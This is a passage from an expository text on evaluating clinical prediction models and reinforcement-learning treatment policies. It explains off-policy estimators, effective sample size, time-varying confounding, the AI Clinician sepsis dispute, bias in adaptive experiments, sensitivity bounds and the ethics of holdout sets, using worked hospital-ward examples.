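Wisconsin's records lacked the second item. Login data existed only from 2018 and identified the district but not the school or student, and staff could download every score in the district in one visit. The data therefore showed that about two-thirds of districts logged on each year, but not whether a counsellor had ever looked at a particular student's score.

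The reason for an override is the hardest item to collect well. If software asked for a reason only when staff rejected an alert, the records in the example of the 100 flagged patients would include how the 50 untreated patients looked, but not how the 50 whom nurses treated as advised looked. The analyst could not tell how many of the 13 treated patients who deteriorated had looked ill beforehand, so treatment would still seem to have little effect. Nurses would need to record their impression of every flagged patient, preferably before seeing the alert.

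## Estimating how another decision rule would have performed

A log is more useful if it also contains each action's propensity, the probability that the policy would choose it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues trace this point to earlier research on evaluating policies from records. With propensities, a hospital can use data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. This method, called off-policy evaluation, estimates the average result of a rule for choosing actions, not the effect of a single prediction.

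Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the data need to cover only the situations and actions that the policy would lead to.

### Three estimators

Suppose the ward flags 1,000 patients and a computer picks 10% of them at random to go untreated. Of the 100 untreated patients, 40 deteriorate, and of the 900 treated patients, 180 deteriorate. The hospital wants to know how many would deteriorate if it treated nobody.

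For each patient i = 1, …, n, let xᵢ be the recorded features, aᵢ the action taken and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. Let e(a | x) be the propensity of action a for a patient with features x, and π(a | x) the probability of that action under the new policy.

**The outcome model.** The analyst fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome for each kind of patient under each action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would choose:

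**V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a)**

The simplest model here predicts the untreated patients' average for everyone, so V = 0.40. The estimate is unbiased if the model gives the right average outcome wherever the new policy would use it. Where records are scarce, the model has to extrapolate, and the estimate alone doesn't show this.

**Inverse propensity weighting.** This method uses the recorded outcomes directly and gives more weight to actions that were rare in the records:

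**V = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ**

Each untreated patient had a 10% chance of going untreated, so each counts as ten patients. Treated patients get a weight of zero because the new policy would never treat them. The estimate is (40 × 10)/1,000 = 0.40. It is unbiased if the propensities are right and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

**The doubly robust estimator.** This starts from the model's prediction and adds a weighted average of the model's errors:

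**V = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / e(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × [yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }**

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 30% risk of deterioration without treatment. Its prediction for the 100 untreated patients is 30 deteriorations, 10 fewer than occurred. Each of those 10 has a weight of 10, so the correction is 100/1,000, or 0.10, which brings the estimate from 0.30 back to 0.40. The estimator is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct.

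| Model's untreated risk | Assumed chance of going untreated | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (right) | 10% (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 30% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

All three methods also need exchangeability, which holds here because chance decided who went untreated.

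The hospital can use the same records to estimate how other policies would have performed. Suppose, as in the example of the nurses' overrides, that half of the flagged patients have an untreated risk of 60% and half a risk of 20%, and that treatment halves both. The hospital is short of nurses and considers treating only the sicker half. The records contain 450 treated patients from that half, 135 of whom deteriorated, and 50 untreated patients from the other half, 10 of whom deteriorated. Weighting gives an estimate of 135/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 250 deteriorations per 1,000 flagged patients. Treating everyone would lead to 200 and treating nobody to 400, so treating only the sicker half would provide three-quarters of the benefit with half the treatments.

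### What rare actions cost

The weighted estimate of 0.40 for treating nobody has a standard error of √[(0.40/0.10 − 0.40²)/1,000], or about 0.06, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.52. If the computer had left only 1% of patients untreated, the estimate would depend entirely on about 10 patients, each with a weight of 100. The standard error would be about 0.20, and the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.79.

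Part of this error comes from chance variation in how many patients go untreated. Analysts can remove that part by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, a method called weighted importance sampling. This reduces the two standard errors to about 0.05 and 0.15 but adds a small bias when data are scarce. The doubly robust estimator reduces them about as much if its outcome model predicts the average well, and more if the model also predicts from the recorded features which patients will deteriorate. But if every patient is treated, there are no untreated outcomes to correct the model's predictions, so the estimate depends entirely on unchecked predictions.

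### Long sequences of decisions

Many treatments involve repeated decisions, and the weights for each decision are multiplied together. Suppose a policy fixes ten yes-or-no choices, and the staff who produced the records made each choice by flipping a coin. A record matches the policy at every step with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Out of 10,000 records, about ten would match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the analyst would discard the rest. If staff had agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 35% of the records would match.

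*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss for a computer-generated sepsis policy. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had received exactly the treatment it recommended throughout. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of about 15 hours, compared with about 52 for all patients, so the evaluation mostly described short stays. Even a policy that always chose doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

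Policies that choose by chance avoid weights of exactly zero, but a few records can still dominate. The effective sample size measures this:

**ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)**

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are equal. If one of 500 records has a weight of 100 and the others have weights of 0.1, it is about 2. Suppose that, at each decision, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action is either 0.5 or 1.5 times the clinicians' probability, with equal chance. With 500 records, the effective sample size would be about 400 after one decision but only about 9 after 18 decisions, or three days at four-hour intervals.

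Training a policy to imitate clinicians is not enough to keep its effective sample from collapsing. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained only to copy clinicians' choices had an effective sample of 2.46 out of 500 patients.

Some estimators lose less information by weighting each result only by the choices made before it. This helps in diabetes care, where blood sugar readings arrive all day, but not when the only outcome is survival, which is measured after all the decisions have been made.

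### When one treatment changes the next

Repeated decisions also create a form of confounding that ordinary adjustment cannot remove. Suppose staff randomly choose 500 of 1,000 patients to treat in the morning. By evening, 100 of the treated patients and 300 of the untreated ones are unstable. Staff then treat 80% of the unstable patients and 20% of the stable ones. Without evening treatment, 50% of unstable patients and 10% of stable ones deteriorate, and evening treatment halves both risks.

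If staff never treated anyone, 60% of patients would become unstable and 34% would deteriorate. If they treated everyone both times, 9% would deteriorate. But of the 220 patients who got no treatment at either time, only 21% deteriorated, because staff had picked out most of the unstable patients for evening treatment. Of the 160 patients treated both times, 15% deteriorated. Comparing these two groups directly therefore suggests that treatment reduces deterioration by 6 percentage points, when the true reduction is 25.

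The obvious remedy, comparing patients in the same evening condition, hides the benefit of the morning treatment, which worked by keeping patients stable. Among unstable patients with no evening treatment, half deteriorate whether or not they had the morning treatment, and it makes no difference in the other groups either, so it seems useless. If the records also omit frailty, this comparison can even make the morning treatment look harmful, because patients who become unstable despite it are likely to be the frailest.

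The evening condition is thus both a result of the first treatment and a cause of the second. Weighting handles this by using the condition only to calculate the propensity of each decision. For the patients whom staff never treated, the calculation is:

| Evening condition | Patients | Deteriorated | Chance of no treatment at either time | Weight | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
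| Unstable | 60 | 30 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 10 | 300 |
| Stable | 160 | 16 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 2.5 | 40 |

The total is 340 per 1,000, which is correct. An outcome model can also get this answer if it first predicts how many patients become unstable and then how many in each group deteriorate: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. Statisticians call this g-computation. Models fitted with the sequential weights are called marginal structural models. Zhao (2026) lists both among the tools for confounding over time in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

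Both methods assume exchangeability at every decision, given the patient's recorded history up to that point. Computer scientists usually replace the history with a short summary of the patient's current state, which may omit something that influenced the doctor. Zhao warns that assuming such a summary is sufficient does not prove that confounding is gone. The summary can also be arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy from them, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

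### The AI Clinician dispute

The best-known attempt to evaluate a treatment policy this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of decisions from their eventual results, to data from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital. The program sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours. It received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient died.

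The researchers built 500 versions of the policy, picked the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations. The researchers called for prospective trials before clinical use.

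Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, partly because a policy of giving no drugs outscored the clinicians in most of the evaluations. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the reply by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), agreed that this score was misleading. The estimator discards every patient who received a drug, so the no-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients. The reply argued that the same error could not be inflating the AI policy's score, because that policy prescribes more vasopressors than the clinicians do. It also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

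The objection about replication is fair, but the defence of the estimator is incomplete. Giving more drugs rules out one way the matching patients could be unusually healthy, but not others, such as the short stays that Gottesman and colleagues found. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reasonable overlap for a single decision, but if the share were 5% at each step, only 1 patient in 400 would match for two steps and 1 in 8,000 for three.

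Gottesman's team included Komorowski, Celi and another author of the AI Clinician paper, and the policy they tested was a similar one. They ran several estimators on it, with these results:

- Unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
- An outcome model gave the policy a value of about 70, although a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would score only about 50.
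- A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it shared the outcome model's optimism.
- A weighted estimator without a model ranked "never treat" above all the other policies, including the doctors'.

They also tested the comparison of matched and unmatched doses. Mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the learned policy, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most of the doses these policies recommended were close to zero on the chart's scale, so the patients whose doses matched were mainly those on low doses. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is therefore weak evidence for its recommendations.

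Learning methods can favor actions that are rare in the data. Nearly all very sick patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die, so a program may rate something doctors rarely try as more effective. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why an evaluation might score such a policy well. Most patients who died had received treatment, so the evaluation gives their deaths almost no weight when it estimates the results of withholding treatment.

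The records could not support a precise comparison between the two policies, and the 2019 reply acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem". But none of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was bad, since more vasopressor and less fluid may help some patients.

### Health-care evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Most health-care studies still depend on this kind of evidence. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies published since 2016. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, three tested their policies in prospective human trials, and two used simulators. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) found that evaluation methods varied widely between studies and called for a standard benchmark.

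Many recent studies use fitted Q-evaluation, which models outcomes over a sequence of decisions. It first fits a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's state and treatment at the last decision. That model's prediction for the treatment the new policy would choose becomes the target for the model of the previous decision, and the process repeats back to the first decision. This avoids multiplying weights, but errors in one model can carry over into the models for earlier decisions.

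Frost and colleagues found that grouping records into fixed time intervals, a routine step in preparing the data, can distort this method's estimates. Forty-three of the 50 studies had grouped records this way, as the AI Clinician did. Suppose a nurse sees high blood sugar at one o'clock and raises the insulin at two. If the analyst groups everything from noon to four into one interval, and pairs each treatment with measurements from the interval before, the high reading seems to come after the insulin. In real intensive care records, grouping reversed the order of more than 70% of such pairs that fell within one interval.

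The researchers then trained three algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and ran the resulting policies in the same simulator. With four-hour intervals, all three policies did worse than the simulated clinician who produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved when it used the grouped data, but its predictions were fairly accurate on the ungrouped data. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the error may differ in a hospital. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found the best and most stable overall results with intervals of one or two hours, not the usual four.

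Poor adjustment for prognosis can make a learned policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated learned policies for preventing blood clots, using records from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance sampling was unusable, with an effective sample of 0.21%. Fitted Q-evaluation showed a gain over doctors of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

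This change should not have affected the comparison between the policies in a sound evaluation. A prediction based only on a patient's condition at admission is the same under either policy, so subtracting it lowers both policies' values equally. The fall therefore suggests that the original evaluation had credited the learned policy with differences in patients' prognosis. Rhee also found that the values a learning algorithm assigns to its own policy were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate fitted Q-evaluation.

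Pei and colleagues built a sepsis policy in which a language model trained on clinicians' choices proposes eight treatments and a separate model picks the one with the highest estimated value. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. This estimate depends mostly on the outcome model, because the effective sample was only 1.9 out of 500 patients, one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, and the researchers had capped 47% of the individual probability ratios. The interval was calculated with the outcome model held fixed. One of the comparison policies scored 1.136, although no policy can score above 1.

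At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the clinicians' own until no action was more than 20 times as likely under one as under the other. For a version that used a numerical model to propose treatments, the effective sample size never fell below 97. Choosing the best of eight proposals gained only 0.010 over using the proposals directly, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.062. Blending made the estimates more reliable, but they apply to more cautious policies. It would also shrink a real gain, so this result does not refute the earlier one.

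Several estimators can agree and still be wrong if they share a false assumption. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, four estimators all ranked the proposed sedation policy first, with estimated improvements of 24% to 29% over copying clinicians, and the study treats the narrow spread as a sign of stability. Zhao considers agreement a useful diagnostic but thinks the estimators' shared assumptions still need to be checked. If sicker patients received different doses for unrecorded reasons, all four estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

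### Data from a system that learns as it goes

The ward's computer left patients untreated at a fixed rate, but many systems change their choices as results arrive, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose someone flips a fair coin once and flips it again only if the first flip is a success. Half the time, the only flip is a failure and the average is 0. A quarter of the time, a success is followed by a failure and the average is 0.5. In the remaining quarter, both flips are successes and the average is 1. The expected average is therefore 0.375, below the coin's true success rate of 0.5, because a second flip can offset a first success but never a first failure.

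A system that drops options after bad early results underrates them for the same reason. Suppose a hospital tries many treatments, each of which works for half of patients. It tests each treatment on four patients and continues with 100 more only if at least two respond. By chance, it drops 31% of the treatments, and their average recorded success rate is 20%. The treatments it keeps average 50.5%. The records would show a clear difference between the kept and dropped treatments, even though all of them are equally effective.

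*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bias can arise even if the system never drops an option. In the paper's example, an experiment chooses between two identical options with equal probability for its first half, then chooses the one that is ahead 90% of the time, and each option's average is still too low.

Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias but can produce individual estimates that are far off. In a version of the coin game where a second flip always follows a success but follows a failure with probability 10%, weighting counts a second flip after a failure ten times. The expected estimate is then exactly 0.5. But in 1 game out of 40, the first flip fails and a second flip succeeds, which gives an estimate of (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for a rate that cannot exceed 1. Over a long experiment, the spread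 of the estimates depends on early luck. An option that starts badly yields little data and large weights, so its estimate is less precise than that of an option that starts well and yields plenty of data. The estimates therefore don't follow the normal distribution that standard confidence intervals assume.

Hadad and colleagues solve this by adding a further set of weights to the doubly robust estimator. Let Γₜ be the doubly robust score for an option at step t, meaning the term in braces in the earlier formula, and let eₜ be the option's propensity at that step. The estimate is:

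**V = Σₜ hₜΓₜ / Σₜ hₜ**

The variance of each score is roughly proportional to 1/eₜ, where eₜ is the option's chance of being chosen at step t. If the weight hₜ on each score is proportional to √eₜ, every step contributes roughly the same variance, whatever happened earlier. An outcome recorded when the option had a 1% chance then has a total weight of √eₜ/eₜ = 10 instead of 100. The estimate gains a small bias, but as the data grow the bias disappears and the estimate's distribution becomes normal, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid again. A second version reduces the weight of unlikely observations further and usually gives narrower intervals.

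The researchers tested the method in simulated experiments with three options and up to 100,000 steps. When the options were similar or identical, ordinary intervals around the simple average missed the true value far too often, while the adaptively weighted intervals contained it about as often as they should. This held even when the worst option had only about 50 observations.

The method requires the system to log its propensities, and they must not shrink too quickly. It cannot give a reliable estimate for an option that the system has stopped trying, such as the treatments dropped after four patients. It also assumes that people respond to each option the same way throughout, and that the analyst fixes the length of the experiment in advance. The simple average is often closer to the truth when one option is clearly better. Analysts can pair that average with confidence sequences, intervals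 that stay valid whenever the experiment stops, but these are usually wider.

### Bounds for hidden confounding

More data and better weights reduce sampling error but do not correct for unrecorded reasons for treatment. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this hidden confounding either. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a narrow interval above the current policy's value indicates that a new policy is safe to deploy, which is true only if exchangeability holds.

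Analysts who doubt exchangeability can calculate how much their estimate could change if exchangeability failed by a stated amount. Suppose the ward has the same records as before, but nurses, not a computer, decided which 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients went untreated, so the odds of going untreated were 1 to 9. The analyst assumes that unrecorded factors could raise or lower any patient's odds by at most a factor of Γ (here a single number, not Hadad's score).

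If Γ is 2, a patient's odds of going untreated could be as low as 1 to 18 or as high as 2 to 9. Each untreated patient therefore stands for between 5.5 and 19 patients, instead of 10. The 40 who deteriorated stand for at least 40 × 5.5 = 220 patients, and the 60 who stayed well stand for at least 60 × 5.5 = 330. So between 220 and 670 (1,000 − 330) of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate if untreated.

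| Largest effect of hidden factors on the odds (Γ) | Possible untreated risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 40% |
| 1.2 | 34% to 47% |
| 1.5 | 28% to 58% |
| 2 | 22% to 67% |
| No limit | 4% to 94% |

These ranges do not narrow as the number of patients grows, and sampling error widens them. At Γ = 2, the treatment might have no effect. In that case, 220 patients would deteriorate with or without it, and nurses would have left those patients untreated at twice the average odds. The hospital cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data and has to judge it, perhaps by checking how strongly recorded signs of illness affect nurses' choices.

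Over a sequence of decisions, the uncertainty multiplies just as the weights do. If hidden factors could make each step's weight wrong by a factor of 1.2, the weight for ten steps could be wrong by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. A range of estimates that allowed for this error would often be too wide to show which of two treatment policies is better.

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an apparent effect. For a risk ratio R above 1, it equals R + √[R(R − 1)]. On the ward, going untreated doubles the risk, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. This seems more reassuring than the bound at Γ = 2 because the E-value limits how strongly the hidden factor can affect the outcome, while the bound allows that factor to determine the outcome completely.

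Rhee's stroke study shows how an E-value can mislead. The apparent gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only a very strong hidden factor could explain it, yet most of the gain disappeared after adjustment for recorded prognosis. Rhee concludes that E-values do not cover confounding carried by the reward. Another weakness is that the calculation converts the gain into a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, so more data would raise the E-value even if the gain stayed the same size.

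When a lottery decides who goes untreated, Γ is 1 by design, and sampling error is the only uncertainty left in the ward's estimate of 40%.

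## Withholding or randomising the model's advice

A hospital can randomly select a group of patients to treat without the model's influence. Liley and colleagues suggested such a holdout set as one of three remedies for the damage from naive updating. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large a holdout set should be.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses the ward alert, which flags 10,000 patients a year, and withholds the alert for a random 1,000 of them. About 400 deteriorate, so the estimated untreated risk is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. If staff had seen the alerts, only about 200 of these patients would have deteriorated, so withholding the alerts leads to about 200 more patients deteriorating.

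Withholding only 100 alerts would allow about 20 extra deteriorations but raise the standard error to 4.9 points. The estimate would still be precise enough to show that the alert works, because the gap between 40% and 20% is about four times its standard error. But it would be too imprecise to show that untreated risk had drifted from 40% to 35%.

The hospitals can limit the lottery to flagged patients if the alert is the model's only influence on care, since the records of unflagged patients already show how they fare without it. If staff see a score for every patient, the holdout set has to include patients at every level of risk. In either case, the hospitals have to choose the holdout patients at random before staff see the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who were scored but not treated can't replace a holdout set, because staff had reasons for not treating them.

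### Balancing two kinds of harm

A larger holdout set gives developers better data for the next model, but more patients go without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as a total cost:

**ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)**

Here n is the number of patients held out, and N is n plus the number of patients the updated model will later score. k₁ is the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a patient whose staff use a model trained on n held-out patients. The cost can be deaths, money or anything else the hospital wants to reduce.

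On the ward, we count deteriorations, so k₁ is 0.40. Suppose that a perfect model would reduce the risk to 0.20 and that a model trained on n patients would reduce it to 0.20 + 20/n. The table shows the extra deteriorations among 10,000 flagged patients, compared with using a perfect model for everyone.

| Patients held out | Extra deteriorations in the holdout set | Extra deteriorations later, from errors in the new model | Total |
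|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 480 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 30 | 830 |

The best hold-out size is √(20 × 10,000/0.20) = 1,000. With four times as many patients it would double to 2,000, so the share of patients held out would fall from 10% to 5%. Large hospital systems can therefore hold out a smaller share of their patients than small ones can. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. In the table, holding out 100 patients instead of 1,000 adds 1,620 deteriorations, while holding out 2,000 adds 100.

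They prove that a single best size exists under four assumptions:

- The cost of a held-out patient does not depend on how many others are held out.
- More training data makes the model more useful.
- Each additional patient improves the model less than the one before.
- A model trained on very few patients is worse than no model, and one trained on enough patients is better. In the example, the two are equal at 100 patients.

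Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare holdout sets with naive updating and with never updating. They assume that the true risks keep drifting, that the model's squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of its training sample, and that wrong scores harm patients in proportion to that error. Under these assumptions, the total excess harm from either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a holdout set and increasingly frequent updates, it can grow as N^(2/3), so a population a thousand times as large would have only a hundred times the excess harm.

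Their proof covers any method that leaves a lasting bias in the estimated risks. They argue that every method without a holdout set will leave such a bias, because doctors' decisions are too nuanced to reconstruct from records. This is the weakest step in the argument, and they accept that other methods may be preferable when hospitals can observe more detail. For example, if nurses record their intended treatment before each alert, a hospital may be able to estimate the untreated risk without withholding any advice.

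### Two algorithms for choosing the size

A hospital can estimate k₁ from patients treated before it had a score. k₂(n) is harder to estimate because nobody has used models trained on every possible number of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest fitting models to samples of different sizes from existing data, measuring their errors, and converting error into cost using a few direct observations or expert judgement. They offer two algorithms that limit how many of these estimates are needed.

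The parametric algorithm assumes that k₂(n) follows a power law, an^(−b) + c. It has four steps.

1. Estimate k₂(n) at a few sizes and fit the curve.
2. Calculate the best holdout size and its confidence interval.
3. Estimate k₂(n) at the new size expected to narrow that interval most.
4. Refit the curve and repeat.

The emulation algorithm assumes less about the shape of the cost curve. It fits the total cost with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a measure of uncertainty at every point. It then tries the size with the greatest expected improvement over the lowest cost found so far, and stops when the expected improvement is too small to matter.

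In simulations, the parametric algorithm was more precise when its assumption about the shape of the learning curve was true. When the curve had a bump that gave the total cost two low points, the parametric algorithm chose a size between them, far from the best one, while the emulation algorithm found both. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that a developer who is unsure of the curve's shape run both algorithms and favour emulation if their results differ.

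They apply the algorithms to ASPRE, a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes high blood pressure. Doctors can give aspirin to women at high risk. In a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score refitted every five years would cover about 400,000 pregnancies. The parametric algorithm gave a hold-out size of 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), and the emulation algorithm gave 13,313. Both are around 3% of the total, and the expected number of cases over five years differed by only eight (8,172 and 8,164).

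Withholding the score from 10,271 women would lead to roughly 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia. This is a range because the paper gives two rates of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they based their learning curve on synthetic data designed to resemble it.

### The ethical dispute

Ansari and colleagues object that a holdout set amounts to a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. Once an alert is part of clinicians' routine and has become standard care, patients without it may be at greater risk or receive less than their fair share of staff time. If the hospitals in the example kept withholding 1,000 alerts a year, about 1,000 extra patients would deteriorate over five years, even though the first 100 withheld alerts would probably have been enough to show that the alert works.

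Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to withhold scores from some patients can be the less ethical choice. A holdout set limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to the patients in it, whereas a model trained on distorted outcomes can give inaccurate predictions for everyone. They accept that a holdout set is impossible where leaving even one patient without a score would be intolerable, but everyone then has to rely on a less accurate model. Withholding is easier to defend when the outcome is not life-threatening and existing practice already identifies most cases, as with tooth decay.

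The figure of 200 extra deteriorations also depends on the alert being helpful. At the hypothetical cancer centre, where the model harmed patients, those in a holdout set would have done better than the rest. A hospital that has never measured its model's effect does not know whether withholding the model would harm patients or protect them.

Medical ethicists commonly accept a randomised trial while experts are uncertain which option is better, a condition called equipoise. By that standard, the case for withholding the model's advice is strongest when a hospital first starts using the model. It weakens once the hospital has good evidence of benefit, though that evidence goes out of date as patients, treatments and staff change. A temporary holdout set therefore seems easier to justify than a permanent one. The hospital could start one before a planned update or when monitoring suggests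 a problem, and end it once it has enough data.

### Designs that withhold less

**Randomising near the threshold.** Suppose the hospitals are unsure whether to extend the alert to patients just below the cut-off, 8% of whom deteriorate if untreated. They take 1,000 such patients and send alerts for a random 500. If treatment halves the risk, about 40 of the patients without alerts deteriorate, compared with 20 of those with alerts. Withholding the alerts therefore leads to about 20 extra deteriorations. It would lead to about 100 if the patients had a 40% risk.

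The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5. Because the alerts are randomised, analysts don't have to assume that risk changes smoothly across a cut-off, as they do in studies such as *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. But the result applies only to patients near the threshold, so this design will not detect whether the model has begun to fail among patients with the highest scores.

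In a **staggered roll-out**, a hospital switches an alert on at different times on different wards, in random order. Wards still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. No ward gives up a tool it already uses, and every ward eventually gets the alert, which makes the design easier for staff to accept.

In a staggered roll-out, more wards have the alert as time passes, so analysts must separate its effect from those of seasonal illness and other changes in care. Patients on the same ward also tend to have similar outcomes, which reduces the information each patient adds. In a simple comparison of wards with 100 patients each, if 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between wards, 1,000 patients provide only as much information as 336 patients randomised individually. A staggered roll-out also cannot be used to monitor the model for long, because the comparison ends when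 the last ward starts using the alert.

**Micro-randomised trials** of health apps randomise each prompt instead of each person. In 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported on a six-week trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, with 44 adults. At five times a day chosen by the user, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk (30% probability), a suggestion to break up a period of sitting (30%) or nothing (40%). Over the six weeks, each person could be randomised up to 210 times.

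The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, which averaged 253. Sending a suggestion added 35 steps, or 14%, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps (p = 0.02), while those about sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, sending a suggestion of any kind added 167 steps, but the effect faded over the following weeks. An app trained only on the first week's data would have greatly overestimated the later effect of its prompts.

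This design gets a lot of information from a few people, and nobody goes without prompts for long. It suits actions whose effects appear quickly and then fade. On a ward, where the effects of earlier treatment last for hours, randomising each alert would measure only what one more alert adds. A thirty-minute step count also does not show whether users became healthier.

### Contamination of the comparison group

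Staff retain what they learned from earlier alerts even when an alert is withheld. After a year of alerts, nurses may recognise the kind of patient the model flags and treat such patients without being prompted. Researchers call this contamination, because the model has influenced the care of the group meant to be free of its influence.

Suppose nurses recognise and treat 300 of the 1,000 patients in the holdout set, and these 300 are typical of the whole set. Sixty of them deteriorate, as do 280 of the other 700, so the observed risk is 34% instead of 40%. The alert then appears to lower risk by 14 percentage points, although treatment lowers it by 20. If the hospitals retrained the model on these records and used an alert threshold of 35%, the new model would stop flagging patients whose untreated risk is 40%.

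The 34% figure is a good estimate of what would happen next month if the hospitals switched the alert off, because nurses would still remember what they had learned from it. It is a poor estimate of the risk without treatment, or of how patients would fare with newly hired nurses who had never used the alert.

Contamination can also make an alert look better than it is. Suppose that before the alert was introduced, nurses treated 40% of the patients it would have flagged, and 32% of the whole group deteriorated. Nurses then start to rely on the alert and stop looking for such patients. In the holdout set, where the alert is withheld, they treat none of these patients, and 40% deteriorate. If 20% deteriorate when the alert is shown, it appears to lower risk by 20 points, but it improves on the old practice by only 12.

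If the screen shows no alert for a held-out patient, nurses may take that as a sign of low risk. A message that the score is unavailable would avoid this false reassurance, but nurses would then know that the patient is in the holdout set.

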